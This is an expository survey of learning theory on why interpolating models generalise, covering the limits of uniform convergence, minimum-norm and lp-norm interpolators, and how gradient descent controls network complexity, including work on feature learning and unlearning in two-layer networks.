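A kernel machine is a linear function of a very large, often infinite, set of features, and can be seen as a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. Its minimum-norm interpolator has an explicit formula, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$, where the kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are and the $\alpha_i$ solve a system of linear equations. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, computed this interpolator for six real data sets and two synthetic ones. On the real data, its test error was at or near the lowest reached with any amount of training, so stopping early helped little or not at all.

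The synthetic data had a known Bayes error. In one problem, with 50 inputs and two well-separated classes, adding 1% label noise raised the norm of the solution more than tenfold, but the test error stayed close to the Bayes error. In the other, the classes overlapped and the Bayes error was 15.9%. The interpolating classifiers stayed within 5% of it, and they performed well above chance even with 80% of the labels corrupted. These results show near-optimal prediction but don't prove consistency. A useful bound would have to fall in the narrow band between the Bayes error and the error of guessing.

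Belkin and colleagues also proved that for Gaussian kernels on $d$ inputs, where similarity falls off as $e^{-\|x-z\|^2/2s^2}$, any function that fits $n$ noisy labels with a fixed margin has norm at least $c_1e^{c_2n^{1/d}}$. This is because fitting the noise requires a fat-shattering dimension proportional to $n$, while the functions of norm at most $R$ have a fat-shattering dimension of at most order $(\ln R)^d$. Generalisation bounds that grow as a power of the norm therefore diverge as $n$ increases. The theorem is strongest in low dimensions. Between 10,000 and a million examples, $n^{1/d}$ rises from 100 to 1,000 for $d=2$, but only from 1.20 to 1.32 for $d=50$. The measured norms still grew quickly in the 50-dimensional experiments.

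How easily a kernel fit noise had little relation to its test error. On MNIST, a Laplacian kernel, which is less smooth than a Gaussian one, needed 4 passes over the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones. The Gaussian kernel needed 20 and 873 passes, respectively. The two kernels had very similar test errors, with and without added noise.

Even a rule as simple as nearest neighbours can fit noise exactly without predicting badly. It gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its training error is zero, but with enough data its test error is at most twice the Bayes error. Belkin and colleagues thought that kernel machines, and perhaps deep networks, might need a theory closer to the one for nearest neighbours. In a 2019 talk quoted by Zhou and colleagues, Belkin said there was "no reason" why uniform bounds with tight enough constants should exist.

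### A linear classifier with no useful two-sided bound

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which uniform convergence cannot explain generalisation, even when the function class is made as small as possible. The problem has noise in the inputs but not in the labels.

Each input $x=(v,z)$ has two parts. The few coordinates of $v$ carry the signal: $v=2yu$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The $D$ coordinates of $z$ have nothing to do with the label. They are independent Gaussian variables of variance $32/D$, so $z$ has squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes a single gradient step that raises $yf(x)$ on all the training examples. Its weights are then

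$$w_v=2nu,\qquad w_z=\sum_{i=1}^n y_iz_i.$$

The signal part contributes $\langle w_v,v\rangle=4y$ to the output on every input. The contribution of $z$ depends on whether the classifier was trained on it. If $D=1{,}000n$, the values of $yf(x)$ are as follows, with typical fluctuations of about 1:

| Example | Signal part | Noise part | $yf(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
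| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with $z$ replaced by $-z$ | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise $z_i$ in each training example is one of the terms in $w_z$, so it adds its own squared length to the classifier's output on that example. The noise $z$ in a new example is nearly perpendicular to all of these terms. The classifier therefore has zero training error and a test error of about 0.004%. But if we flip the sign of each $z_i$ in the training sample and keep the labels the same, the classifier gets every example in that sample wrong.

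The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a set of samples with total probability $\delta$, but the set must be the same for all functions. Suppose we keep only the remaining samples and the classifiers that training produces on them. This is the smallest class we can use, because the bound must cover every classifier that training returns on those samples. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, a random sample $S$ and its reversal $S'$ are both among the samples we kept. The classifier trained on $S$ is then in the class, and its test error is close to zero, but its error on $S'$ is 100%. A bound on the absolute difference between test error and error on the sample must therefore be nearly 1, even though every classifier in the class predicts almost perfectly on test data.

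The weights have norm $6\sqrt n$, so with a margin of 36 the usual margin bound is about 1.9 at any sample size. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem shows that using a further property of the weights cannot fix this bound, because any such property would only select a subset of the classifiers that training produces. Setting $w_z$ to zero gives a classifier with few weights and a good bound, but no two-sided argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

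Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to separate two classes of points in 1,000 dimensions, using stochastic gradient descent. One class was spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. The network's test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of training examples $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. To create a counterpart to the reversed sample, they moved every training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the old one, but the network misclassified all of it. They conjecture that deep networks similarly learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points.

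It is uncertain how far this extends to ordinary data. In the linear example, margins are nine times as large on training examples as on new ones for every $n$, but on MNIST, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the difference between training and test margins shrank as the sample grew.

### One-sided bounds, and bounds from the learned function alone

The construction depends on taking the absolute value of the gap between training and test error. On the reversed sample, the classifier's training error is far higher than its test error, which is harmless. Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, object that a guarantee of good prediction needs only to exclude bad functions that do well on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the limitation but reply that existing techniques bound the gap in both directions. Rademacher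 complexity does so because reversing the signs of all the losses leaves it unchanged, so a small value would rule out large deviations either way. When a method predicts well, a purely one-sided bound always exists, since we can restrict the class to functions with low test error, but this is circular because we would have to know the test error first.

Bartlett and Long proved a different negative result, which covers one-sided bounds however they are proved. They consider minimum-norm linear regression and any bound on the excess error (test error minus Bayes error) that uses only the learned function, the number of examples $n$ and the failure probability $\delta$. The bound must hold for all distributions of inputs and labels with sufficiently light tails, and doubling the sample may increase it by at most a constant factor. For some well-behaved distributions with Gaussian inputs, the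 true excess error is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, but for most values of $n$ the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least $1/2$.

The proof compares two situations that lead to the same learned functions. In the first, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so none occurs twice, and overfitting is benign. In the second, both training and test examples come from a finite list of inputs drawn from that distribution, with length a constant multiple of $n$. Many listed inputs occur exactly once in the training sample. At these inputs, the interpolating function returns the noisy training label, while a new label has fresh noise, so the expected squared difference is $2\tau^2$, twice the Bayes error. Other inputs occur several times, but merging the repeats and averaging their labels doesn't change the learned function. After merging, the sample looks like one from a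 continuous distribution. A bound that must be large in the second situation is therefore also large in the first.

A bound that also used the training error could distinguish the two situations. No function can fit an input that occurs twice with different labels, so the training error in the second situation is above zero. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give this as the reason the theorem does not apply to bounds that cover only interpolating functions.

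### Bounding a simpler function instead

The first reply to Nagarajan and Kolter came from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They compare the learned function $\hat f$ with a surrogate $q$, a function that depends less closely on the training sample. The average gap is a sum of three parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat f)-\widehat R(\hat f)\big]=\mathbb E\big[R(\hat f)-R(q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[R(q)-\widehat R(q)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\widehat R(q)-\widehat R(\hat f)\big].$$

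This decomposition is an identity, since the terms with $q$ cancel, but it requires uniform convergence only for the middle part. The surrogate can have a higher training error than $\hat f$ in exchange for a smaller generalisation gap.

For minimum-norm linear regression, Negrea and colleagues choose the function that the method would learn from the same inputs with noiseless labels. Its training error on the noisy labels is the average squared noise, so the last part is about $\tau^2$. The middle part goes to zero by uniform convergence under suitable conditions on the inputs. The first part measures how much fitting noise worsens predictions on new data. Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler had already shown by a separate calculation that it also goes to zero, so the total is $\tau^2$. Negrea and colleagues originally claimed this result under weaker conditions,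 but Tsigler found an error, and the corrected theorem uses the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues.

A second example has no label noise. The inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are 1. The learned classifier misclassifies only the opposites of training inputs, strings with every bit flipped, that are not themselves in the training set. With 10,000 examples, its test error is less than one in $10^{26}$. But the sample of opposites is as likely to be drawn as the original, and the classifier gets all of it wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails again.

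The surrogate redraws the first 30 bits of every training input at random each time it classifies an input. It therefore misclassifies any particular opposite string with a probability of about one in a billion. Uniform convergence works for these randomised classifiers, and the decomposition limits the original classifier's average gap to 0.013 percentage points.

Uniform convergence can be part of an explanation even when it fails for the learned function. This requires finding a suitable surrogate and showing by other means that its test error is close to that of the learned function. In the regression example, only this second step addresses why fitting noise is harmless. Koehler and colleagues add that the approach does not establish low norm as the reason for good prediction, or show how well other interpolating functions of low norm would predict.

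### Considering only functions that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues keep the learned function but change the function class. They study linear regression with a few strong features of variance 1 and $N$ weak features of variance $\lambda/N$ each. Only the strong features affect the label. When $N$ is far larger than $n$, the weak parts of any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $\lambda$. Each training example therefore has its own direction, along which the weights can fit whatever the strong features leave unexplained.

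Storing a residual $r_i$ in this way adds $r_i^2/\lambda$ to the squared norm of the weights. If $w_S$ denotes the weights on the strong features, the minimum-norm interpolator minimises

$$\|w_S\|_2^2+\frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2.$$

This is ridge regression on the strong features, that is, least squares with the penalty $\lambda\|w_S\|_2^2$. The penalty comes from the weak features and is not added explicitly. The weak part of a new input is nearly perpendicular to all the stored directions, so the stored noise hardly affects the prediction. If $\lambda/n$ goes to zero, the penalty becomes negligible and the method is consistent, even though the squared norm of its solution is about $\tau^2n/\lambda$ and grows without limit.

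Uniform convergence over all functions with norms up to that size fails completely here, because the largest absolute gap between test and training error grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n/\lambda}$. Restricting the class to the functions that training is likely to return still leaves the bound too large. Flipping the sign of the weak features flips the sign of the stored noise, so on the flipped sample the learned function predicts $-\tau g_i$ where the label contains $+\tau g_i$. Its error there is about $4\tau^2$, while its test error is about $\tau^2$. A two-sided bound on the gap must therefore be at least $3\tau^2$. When signal and noise have equal variance, this is more than the error of always predicting zero.

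The function that does badly on the reversed sample does not interpolate it. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the supremum only over functions with low norm and zero training error. The class now depends on the sample, but this is an old idea in learning theory. The bound for a finite class whose chosen function makes no training mistakes uses the same restriction. If $\hat w$ is the minimum-norm interpolator and $\alpha\ge1$, they show that, as first $N$ and then $n$ go to infinity,

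$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{\|w\|_2\le\alpha\|\hat w\|_2,\ \widehat R(w)=0}R(w)\;\to\;\alpha^2\tau^2.$$

For $\alpha=1$ this is the Bayes error, so a uniform convergence argument proves consistency. The argument also covers interpolating functions with norms above the minimum, which training might find instead. If the norm is 10% above the minimum, the test error is at most $1.21\tau^2$ in the limit. At 41% above, the worst case reaches $2\tau^2$. Neither a low norm nor a perfect fit is sufficient by itself in this problem.

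The proof uses special properties of the problem, but Zhou and colleagues suggested that, more widely, the test error of every interpolating function with norm at most $B$ might be at most about $B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|_2^2/n$. Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari had proved a bound of this form in 2010, but it was multiplied by $200{,}000\ln^3n$, and proving consistency requires a factor of 1.

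### A bound with the right constant

Koehler and colleagues proved the conjecture for Gaussian inputs. Let the inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and let the labels be $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$. Split the principal directions of $\Sigma$ into two groups, so that $\Sigma=\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2$, usually with a few strong directions in $\Sigma_1$ and many weak ones in $\Sigma_2$. For a set $T$ of vectors, let $W(T)$ be its Gaussian width, here with the absolute value of the inner product, and let $\mathrm{rad}(T)$ be the length of its longest vector. The theorem applies to any closed and bounded set $K$ of weight vectors fixed in advance. For $\delta\le1/4$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

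$$\sup_{w\in K,\ \widehat R(w)=0}R(w)\le\frac{1+\beta}{n}\Big[W(\Sigma_2^{1/2}K)+\big(\mathrm{rad}(\Sigma_2^{1/2}K)+\|\Sigma_2^{1/2}w^*\|_2\big)\sqrt{2\ln(32/\delta)}\Big]^2,$$

where $\beta=C\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}+\sqrt{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_1)/n}\big)$ must be at most 1 and $C$ is a constant no larger than 66.

In typical applications the width is much larger than the other terms in the bracket, so the bound is close to $W^2/n$. Since $W/\sqrt n$ is almost exactly the Gaussian complexity here, the test error of an interpolating function is at most about the square of the complexity. Fitting the noise requires a complexity of at least $\tau$, so the smallest bound the theorem can give is about $\tau^2$. It gives this bound when the class is only just large enough to interpolate.

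The constant comes from the Gaussian minmax theorem, which Yehoram Gordon proved in the 1980s. Ignore the split for simplicity, and write $v=\Sigma^{1/2}(w-w^*)$. The test error is $\tau^2+\|v\|_2^2$, and $w$ interpolates the data if $Zv=\tau g$, where $Z$ is an $n\times d$ matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers and $g$ is the noise vector. Gordon's theorem allows us to replace the matrix with two independent Gaussian vectors, $G$ with $n$ entries and $H$ with $d$. The interpolation condition becomes

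$$\big\|\,\|v\|_2\,G-\tau g\,\big\|_2\le|\langle H,v\rangle|.$$

Both $G$ and $g$ have length close to $\sqrt n$, and they are nearly perpendicular, so the left-hand side is close to $\sqrt{n(\|v\|_2^2+\tau^2)}$. Squaring and dividing by $n$ gives $R(w)\le\langle H,v\rangle^2/n$, and the width bounds the right-hand side. This argument does not use symmetrisation or contraction, which loosen the standard bound by constant factors.

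For the weight vectors with Euclidean norm at most $B$, the theorem gives the conjectured $B^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$, up to a factor that approaches 1, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances and equals $\mathbb E\|x\|_2^2$. To use it, we must know how large $B$ has to be. Koehler and colleagues prove that the smallest interpolating norm is at most about $\|w^*\|_2+\tau\sqrt{n/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2)}$, provided that the weak directions are numerous enough. Together, the two results limit the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator to about

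$$\Big(\tau+\|w^*\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2)/n}\Big)^2.$$

The method is consistent if $\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_1)/n$, $\|w^*\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2)/n}$ and $n\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^2)/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2)^2$ all go to zero. These conditions are slightly more general than those Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler found by analysing the minimum-norm solution directly.

With a single strong feature and $N$ equally weak ones, the three quantities are $1/n$, $\|w^*\|_2\sqrt{\lambda/n}$ and $n/N$. Suppose there are a million examples and 100 million weak features, $\lambda=10{,}000$, and the signal and the noise each have variance 0.5. The squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is then about 51, of which the strong feature contributes only 0.5. Nearly all of the norm comes from fitting noise, but this weight is spread so thinly over the weak features that the test error is only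 about 0.505. With $C=66$, $\delta=0.05$ and a ball just large enough to contain the solution, Koehler and colleagues' theorem guarantees a test error of about 0.6, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The guarantee is therefore informative even with every constant included, which is rare for a model with a hundred times as many parameters as examples. For these values of $\delta$ and $C$, however, the theorem does not apply with fewer than about 32,500 examples, because $\beta$ would be above 1.

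The theorem also applies to norms other than the Euclidean norm. Koehler and colleagues used it to study the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, a method called basis pursuit, and proved it consistent for some problems with noisy labels and Gaussian inputs. This result requires the number of features to grow faster than exponentially in the number of examples.

### Beyond Gaussian inputs

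Gordon's theorem applies only to Gaussian matrices. Koehler and colleagues expected a version of their Euclidean bound to hold for other inputs, but did not prove it. Later work has removed the Gaussian assumption for many norms, mostly by analysing the minimum-norm solution instead of all interpolating functions with low norm. These results show that overfitting can be benign without Gaussian data, but they do not establish whether a uniform bound explains it or what happens when training stops at an interpolating function with a somewhat larger norm.

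Kur and Bizeul obtained the first sharp results of this kind for non-Euclidean norms. Their results cover $\ell_p$ norms, $\|w\|_p=(\sum_i|w_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with $p$ between 1 and 2 but not too close to 1, when the inputs are light-tailed and the signal depends on only a few features. Barzilai and Shamir (*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, September 2026) treat general norms and inputs with independent, light-tailed coordinates. One motivation is that popular optimisers such as Adam tend to find solutions that are small in non-Euclidean norms.

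Their proof starts from the smallest norm with which the weak features can fit the residuals. For Gaussian inputs and many choices of norm, this minimum is nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of the residual vector, whatever its direction. Minimising the total norm then amounts to least squares on the strong features, as in Zhou and colleagues' example. For other inputs, Barzilai and Shamir use a version of the central limit theorem to show that the proportionality still holds approximately when no single residual dominates.

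For every fixed $p>1$, including $p=\infty$, they give conditions under which the minimum-$\ell_p$-norm interpolator is consistent. For $p=2$ and a fixed number of strong features, the conditions reduce to $\lambda\ll n\ll N$, as before. As $p$ approaches 1, the method needs many more weak features. With 10,000 examples, $N$ must be much larger than $10^6$ for $p=1.5$ and much larger than $10^{22}$ for $p=1.1$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

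For $p=1$ the result is false in general. Barzilai and Shamir take more than $2n\cdot2^n$ input coordinates, each a random sign times a constant, and choose a suitable light-tailed distribution for the label noise. With probability at least 1/5, the excess test error of basis pursuit is then at least $\tau^2(\ln n)/9$, which grows without limit, though slowly. For Gaussian inputs with the same covariance and equally many features, Koehler and colleagues' theory gives consistency. The results differ because, with so many random-sign features, every pattern of $n$ signs is likely to occur among them, which makes the $\ell_1$ norm needed to fit the residuals proportional to the largest residual instead of their Euclidean length. Basis pursuit therefore chooses the strong weights to make the largest residual small, and a few extreme noise values can determine the answer. So results for Gaussian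 data may not hold for other data with the same covariance.

*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, October 2026) gives bounds for all $\ell_q$ norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ under three alternative assumptions about the inputs, one of which requires only moderate control of large values. It also reviews an earlier result by Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues for Gaussian inputs and a signal with a single nonzero weight. With $n^2$ features, a norm slightly above $\ell_1$ gives an excess error of about $\tau^2/n$, up to logarithmic factors, while the $\ell_1$ norm gives a larger error of about $\tau^2/\ln n$. The $\ell_1$ norm suits such a signal best, but it is worse at spreading noise harmlessly over the other features.

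All of these theorems concern linear functions. A kernel machine is linear in its features, but those features are not independent Gaussian variables. Kur and Bizeul describe benign overfitting in nonlinear models as much less well understood. Most existing results cover networks that behave almost like linear models during training. *Fit without fear* (2021), a review of interpolation in deep learning, leaves open whether this near-linear behaviour can explain how real networks generalise.

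The linear proofs rely on a known norm and on a formula for the interpolating function that minimises it. There is no such formula for deep networks, and, as Belkin and colleagues noted, it is not clear which norm to use for them. An answer would also have to be precise, because in the linear case an interpolating function with a norm only 41% above the minimum may predict no better than a constant.

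## How gradient descent controls the complexity of the network it finds

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero weights converges to the interpolating function with the smallest norm, so a bound need only cover functions of about that norm. No such rule is known for neural networks in general. Theorists therefore study the training process to learn which functions in a large class it reaches and how complex they are. The results depend on the size of the starting weights, the step size and when training stops.

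### Very wide networks that stay near their starting weights

In a very wide two-layer network, tiny changes to every neuron can add up to a large change in the output. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used this to derive a bound on test error that one can compute before training. Their network is

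$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),$$

with ReLU neurons, inputs of length 1 and labels between $-1$ and 1. The output weights $a_j$ are random signs that never change. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, from small Gaussian starting weights.

Since each neuron moves very little, few neurons switch on or off for any training input. The output is then almost a linear function of the change in the weights, and training depends on the inputs only through an $n\times n$ matrix $H$ with entries

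$$H_{ij}=\frac{z_{ij}\,(\pi-\arccos z_{ij})}{2\pi},\qquad z_{ij}=\langle x_i,x_j\rangle.$$

$H_{ij}$ is $z_{ij}$ times the probability that a random neuron is on for both inputs. It measures how much a weight change that raises the output on $x_i$ also raises the output on $x_j$. The diagonal entries are $1/2$, and $H_{ij}=0$ when $x_i$ and $x_j$ are perpendicular.

Let $y$ be the vector of labels. The smallest weight change that fits them all has Frobenius norm $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$, and gradient descent makes a change of almost exactly this size. In the linear approximation every input has a feature vector of length $\sqrt{1/2}$, so the networks within distance $B$ of the starting weights have Rademacher complexity of about $B/\sqrt{2n}$. The training error is zero, and the usual factor of 2 gives

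$$R(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1 that is zero for a correct prediction, and for the error rate when the labels are $\pm1$.

Two inputs are enough to show how the labels affect the bound. If $z_{12}=0.99$, the inputs are nearly parallel and $H_{12}=0.473$. With equal labels $(1,1)$, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is 2.06. With opposite labels $(1,-1)$, it is 73, because the network has to change its output sharply between two similar inputs. For perpendicular inputs, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is 4 whether the labels are equal or opposite.

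Random labelling often gives similar inputs opposite labels. When the labels are random signs, the average of $y^\top H^{-1}y$ is the sum of $1/\lambda_i$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $H$. These eigenvalues average $1/2$, so their reciprocals average at least 2 and the sum is at least $2n$. The square of the bound is therefore at least 4 on average, so the bound is vacuous at every sample size, as it should be for random labels.

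For labels of the form $y_i=\langle\beta,x_i\rangle^p$, where $p$ is 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}\le3p\,\|\beta\|_2^p$ for any number of examples $n$. The generalisation bound therefore falls as $1/\sqrt n$. For a linear function with $\|\beta\|_2=1$ and 10,000 examples, it is 0.042. But when the inputs are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, these labels have a typical size of only $1/\sqrt d$. Labels of typical size 1 need $\|\beta\|_2=\sqrt d$, which raises the bound to 0.42 for $d=100$.

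The same matrix explains Zhang and colleagues' observation that networks take longer to fit random labels. With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the unfitted part of the labels along the $i$-th eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. In the example with two nearly parallel inputs, the eigenvalues are 0.973 and 0.027, so opposite labels take about 36 times as many steps as equal ones.

Arora and colleagues tested both predictions on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images from each dataset and a network of 10,000 neurons. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all eigenvectors. Training was faster on the true labels, and extremely slow on labels chosen to match the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, the bound rose, and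 its trend almost matched that of the test error.

So this bound passes the test that measures of the whole class fail, because it uses the labels to determine how large a class is necessary. But the theorem does not cover the networks in the experiment, because it requires a width that is a high power of the number of examples. The related theorem on training speed requires at least order $n^7$ neurons, or $10^{28}$ for 10,000 examples. The bound is also too loose for noisy labels. The eigenvalue argument shows that if the labels contain noise of standard deviation $\tau$, the square of the bound is at least $4\tau^2$ on average. The bound therefore stays near $2\tau$ or above, whereas the best possible predictor has an average absolute error of about $0.80\,\tau$ when the noise is Gaussian.

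A more basic limitation is that neurons whose weights barely move cannot pick out the input directions that matter for the labels. Picking out these directions, which theorists call feature learning, requires a different kind of analysis.

### A model with a hidden direction

Montanari and Urbani study a problem in which feature learning, overfitting and growing complexity can all occur in one run. The inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the labels depend on a single hidden direction $u$ of length 1:

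$$y_i=\varphi(\langle u,x_i\rangle)+\tau g_i.$$

The network is the one from the earlier lower bound on weights, with a factor $1/m$ in front of the output sum and first-layer weight vectors of length 1. Gradient flow trains both layers. All output weights start at the same value $a(0)$, the weight vectors start in random directions, and the ratio $\alpha=n/(md)$ of examples to first-layer weights stays fixed as the network grows. Montanari and Urbani run gradient flow on half the squared training error and speed it up by a factor $n/d$. An output weight then changes at the rate

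$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=\alpha\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x_i\rangle).$$

An exact analysis of this system is very difficult, so they make an approximation. For each example, the fitting error $y_i-f(x_i)$ is a random function of the weights. They replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and the same covariance. The covariance depends on the neurons only through

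$$h(q)=\mathbb E\,\sigma(G_1)\sigma(G_2),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are standard Gaussian variables with correlation $q$. The test error of any given set of weights stays exactly the same, because the squared loss involves only means and covariances. But the training error surface changes, and with it the path that gradient flow takes.

Dynamical mean field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials, then describes this path when $n$ and $d$ are very large. It tracks a few functions of time, such as the common output weight $a(t)$ and the alignment $v(t)$ between a neuron's weight vector and $u$, rather than millions of weights. Montanari and Urbani solve the equations numerically and work out what happens as the width $m$ grows. Their derivation is not a proof, but its predictions agreed well with two-layer networks that they trained by stochastic gradient descent on inputs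 with 200 coordinates.

In one test case, the target function $\varphi$ is the same as the activation $\sigma$, with $h(q)=0.9q+q^3/6$ and $\tau=0.3$. Always predicting zero gives a test error of 1.16, the best linear function gives 0.26, and the Bayes error is 0.09. A network reaches the Bayes error if all its neurons point along $u$ and all its output weights are 1.

### Large initial weights

Suppose first that the output weights start at $\gamma_0\sqrt m$, the scale that fitting noise requires. If they stay fixed and $\alpha$ is below 1, gradient flow interpolates pure noise with $\tau=1$ only when $\gamma_0$ is above the critical multiple mentioned earlier, $\gamma^*(\alpha)<1$. An interpolating network may exist at smaller output weights, but gradient flow would not find it.

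When the labels depend on the hidden direction and both layers are trained, training has up to three stages. In the first, which takes a time of order $1/m$, the first-layer weights move by only about $1/\sqrt m$ and the network learns the best linear approximation to $\varphi$. The large output weights amplify these small movements, as in the networks that Arora and colleagues analysed. In the second, at times of order 1, the weight vectors turn far in directions perpendicular to $u$. The training error falls but the test error does not change, so the network is fitting noise and whatever part of the signal it has not learned.

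If $\gamma_0$ is large enough, the network interpolates in this second stage and training ends. Otherwise the output weights grow over a time of order $m$ until they reach the threshold. The threshold depends on the whole residual of the linear fit. In the example the residual has variance 0.26, so the threshold is $\sqrt{0.26}\,\gamma^*(\alpha)$, or at most about 0.51.

The theory also gives the test error after the first stage, which in the example is $0.26+0.17\,\gamma_0^2$. The second term comes from the random nonlinear function that the network computes at the start. This function grows with $\gamma_0$, and training never removes it. The networks with $\gamma_0=1$ and $\gamma_0=2$ both interpolate without learning the hidden direction, but the first has a test error of 0.42 and the second 0.92, which is not much better than always predicting zero.

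### Small initial weights: learning first, overfitting later

If the output weights start at a value $a(0)$ that does not grow with the width, the order of events is quite different. At times of order 1, training error and test error fall together, and in a wide network they are nearly equal. Two equations describe this stage:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\alpha a\,(1-v^2)\big(\hat\varphi'(v)-a\,h'(v^2)\,v\big),\qquad\frac{da}{dt}=\alpha\big(\hat\varphi(v)-a\,h(v^2)\big).$$

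Here $\hat\varphi(v)$ is the average product of $\varphi(\langle u,x\rangle)$ and the output of a neuron with alignment $v$. In the example, $\hat\varphi=h$. The alignment starts near zero but begins to grow at once because $\hat\varphi'(0)=0.9$ is positive. Both variables approach 1, and the test error falls from 1.16 to the Bayes error of 0.09 if the output weights start at 1.

The noise does not appear in these equations because the network is still too simple to fit it. As long as the output weights are of order 1, the Gaussian complexity is of order $\sqrt{d/n}=1/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, which is far below $\tau$ in a wide network, so fitting noise can lower the training error only slightly.

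That slight gain keeps the output weights growing slowly. Montanari and Urbani calculate a correction to $a(t)$ proportional to $t/m$, which suggests that the first stage ends at times of order $m$. In between, the training error falls slowly, the generalisation gap stays small and the test error remains roughly constant.

Once $t$ reaches order $m$, the output weights grow to order $\sqrt m$ and the training error falls to zero. The test error rises, and the alignment with the hidden direction falls to order $1/\sqrt m$. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The network keeps the linear part of the signal, which is proportional to $av$ and stays of order 1, but loses the cubic part, which is proportional to $av^3$ and falls to order $1/m$. In the example, their formula for fixed output weights gives a final test error between 0.26 and 0.30, about three times its value after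 the first stage. A network with large initial weights below the threshold ends at about the same error.

During the last stage, the complexity changes slowly and everything else adjusts quickly. At each moment the training and test errors are close to those of a network whose output weights stay fixed at their current size. Whether the two networks' errors are exactly equal in the limit is an open question. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, a follow-up from February 2026, studies stochastic gradient descent with discrete steps and also separates a fast variable, the first layer's alignment, from slow ones, the second-layer weights.

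### Early stopping, and why width delays overfitting

The best time to stop training in this model is at the end of the first stage, when the network has learned the signal and has hardly begun to fit the noise. Practitioners have stopped training early since at least the late 1980s, and the theory was already well developed for linear models. Montanari and Urbani add a mechanism for networks that learn features, in which stopping early keeps the output weights, and therefore the complexity, well below the level needed to fit the noise. This agrees with Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn the patterns in real labels before they memorise random ones.

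A rough calculation explains the time of order $m$. When only noise is left to fit, an output weight grows at a rate of $\alpha$ times the average product of the noise and one neuron's output. This product is at most of order $\tau\sqrt{d/n}=\tau/\sqrt{\alpha m}$, so the rate is at most of order $\tau\sqrt{\alpha/m}$. Interpolation requires output weights of order $\tau\sqrt{\alpha m}$, and dividing this size by the rate gives a time of order $m$.

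At a fixed ratio $n/(md)$, a network with 400 neurons starts to overfit about four times as late as one with 100. This goes against the intuition that larger networks overfit more easily, although the larger network also has four times as many examples. If the data stay the same and only the width grows, overfitting still takes a time of order $m$, but learning the signal takes a time of order $1/\alpha=md/n$, which also grows in proportion to $m$. By this estimate, the ratio of the two times is about $n/d$ whatever the width, so the separation between learning and overfitting depends on the number of examples per input dimension.

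When there are many examples per dimension, training does not have to stop at a precise moment. With $\alpha=0.3$ and 10,000 neurons, there are 3,000 examples per dimension, and the test error stays near its minimum over a long stretch of training.

### What is proved about the two stages

Montanari and Urbani prove two of their results for the original network, without the Gaussian approximation. The first shows that overfitting cannot begin too early. Gradient flow never increases the training error, so the errors $y_i-f(x_i)$ stay bounded on average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the rate of change of each output weight. With high probability, every output weight is at most $a_0+a_1t$ in absolute value at every time $t$, where $a_0$ bounds the initial weights and $a_1$ depends on $\alpha$, the noise level, $a_0$ and the Lipschitz constants of $\sigma$ and $\varphi$.

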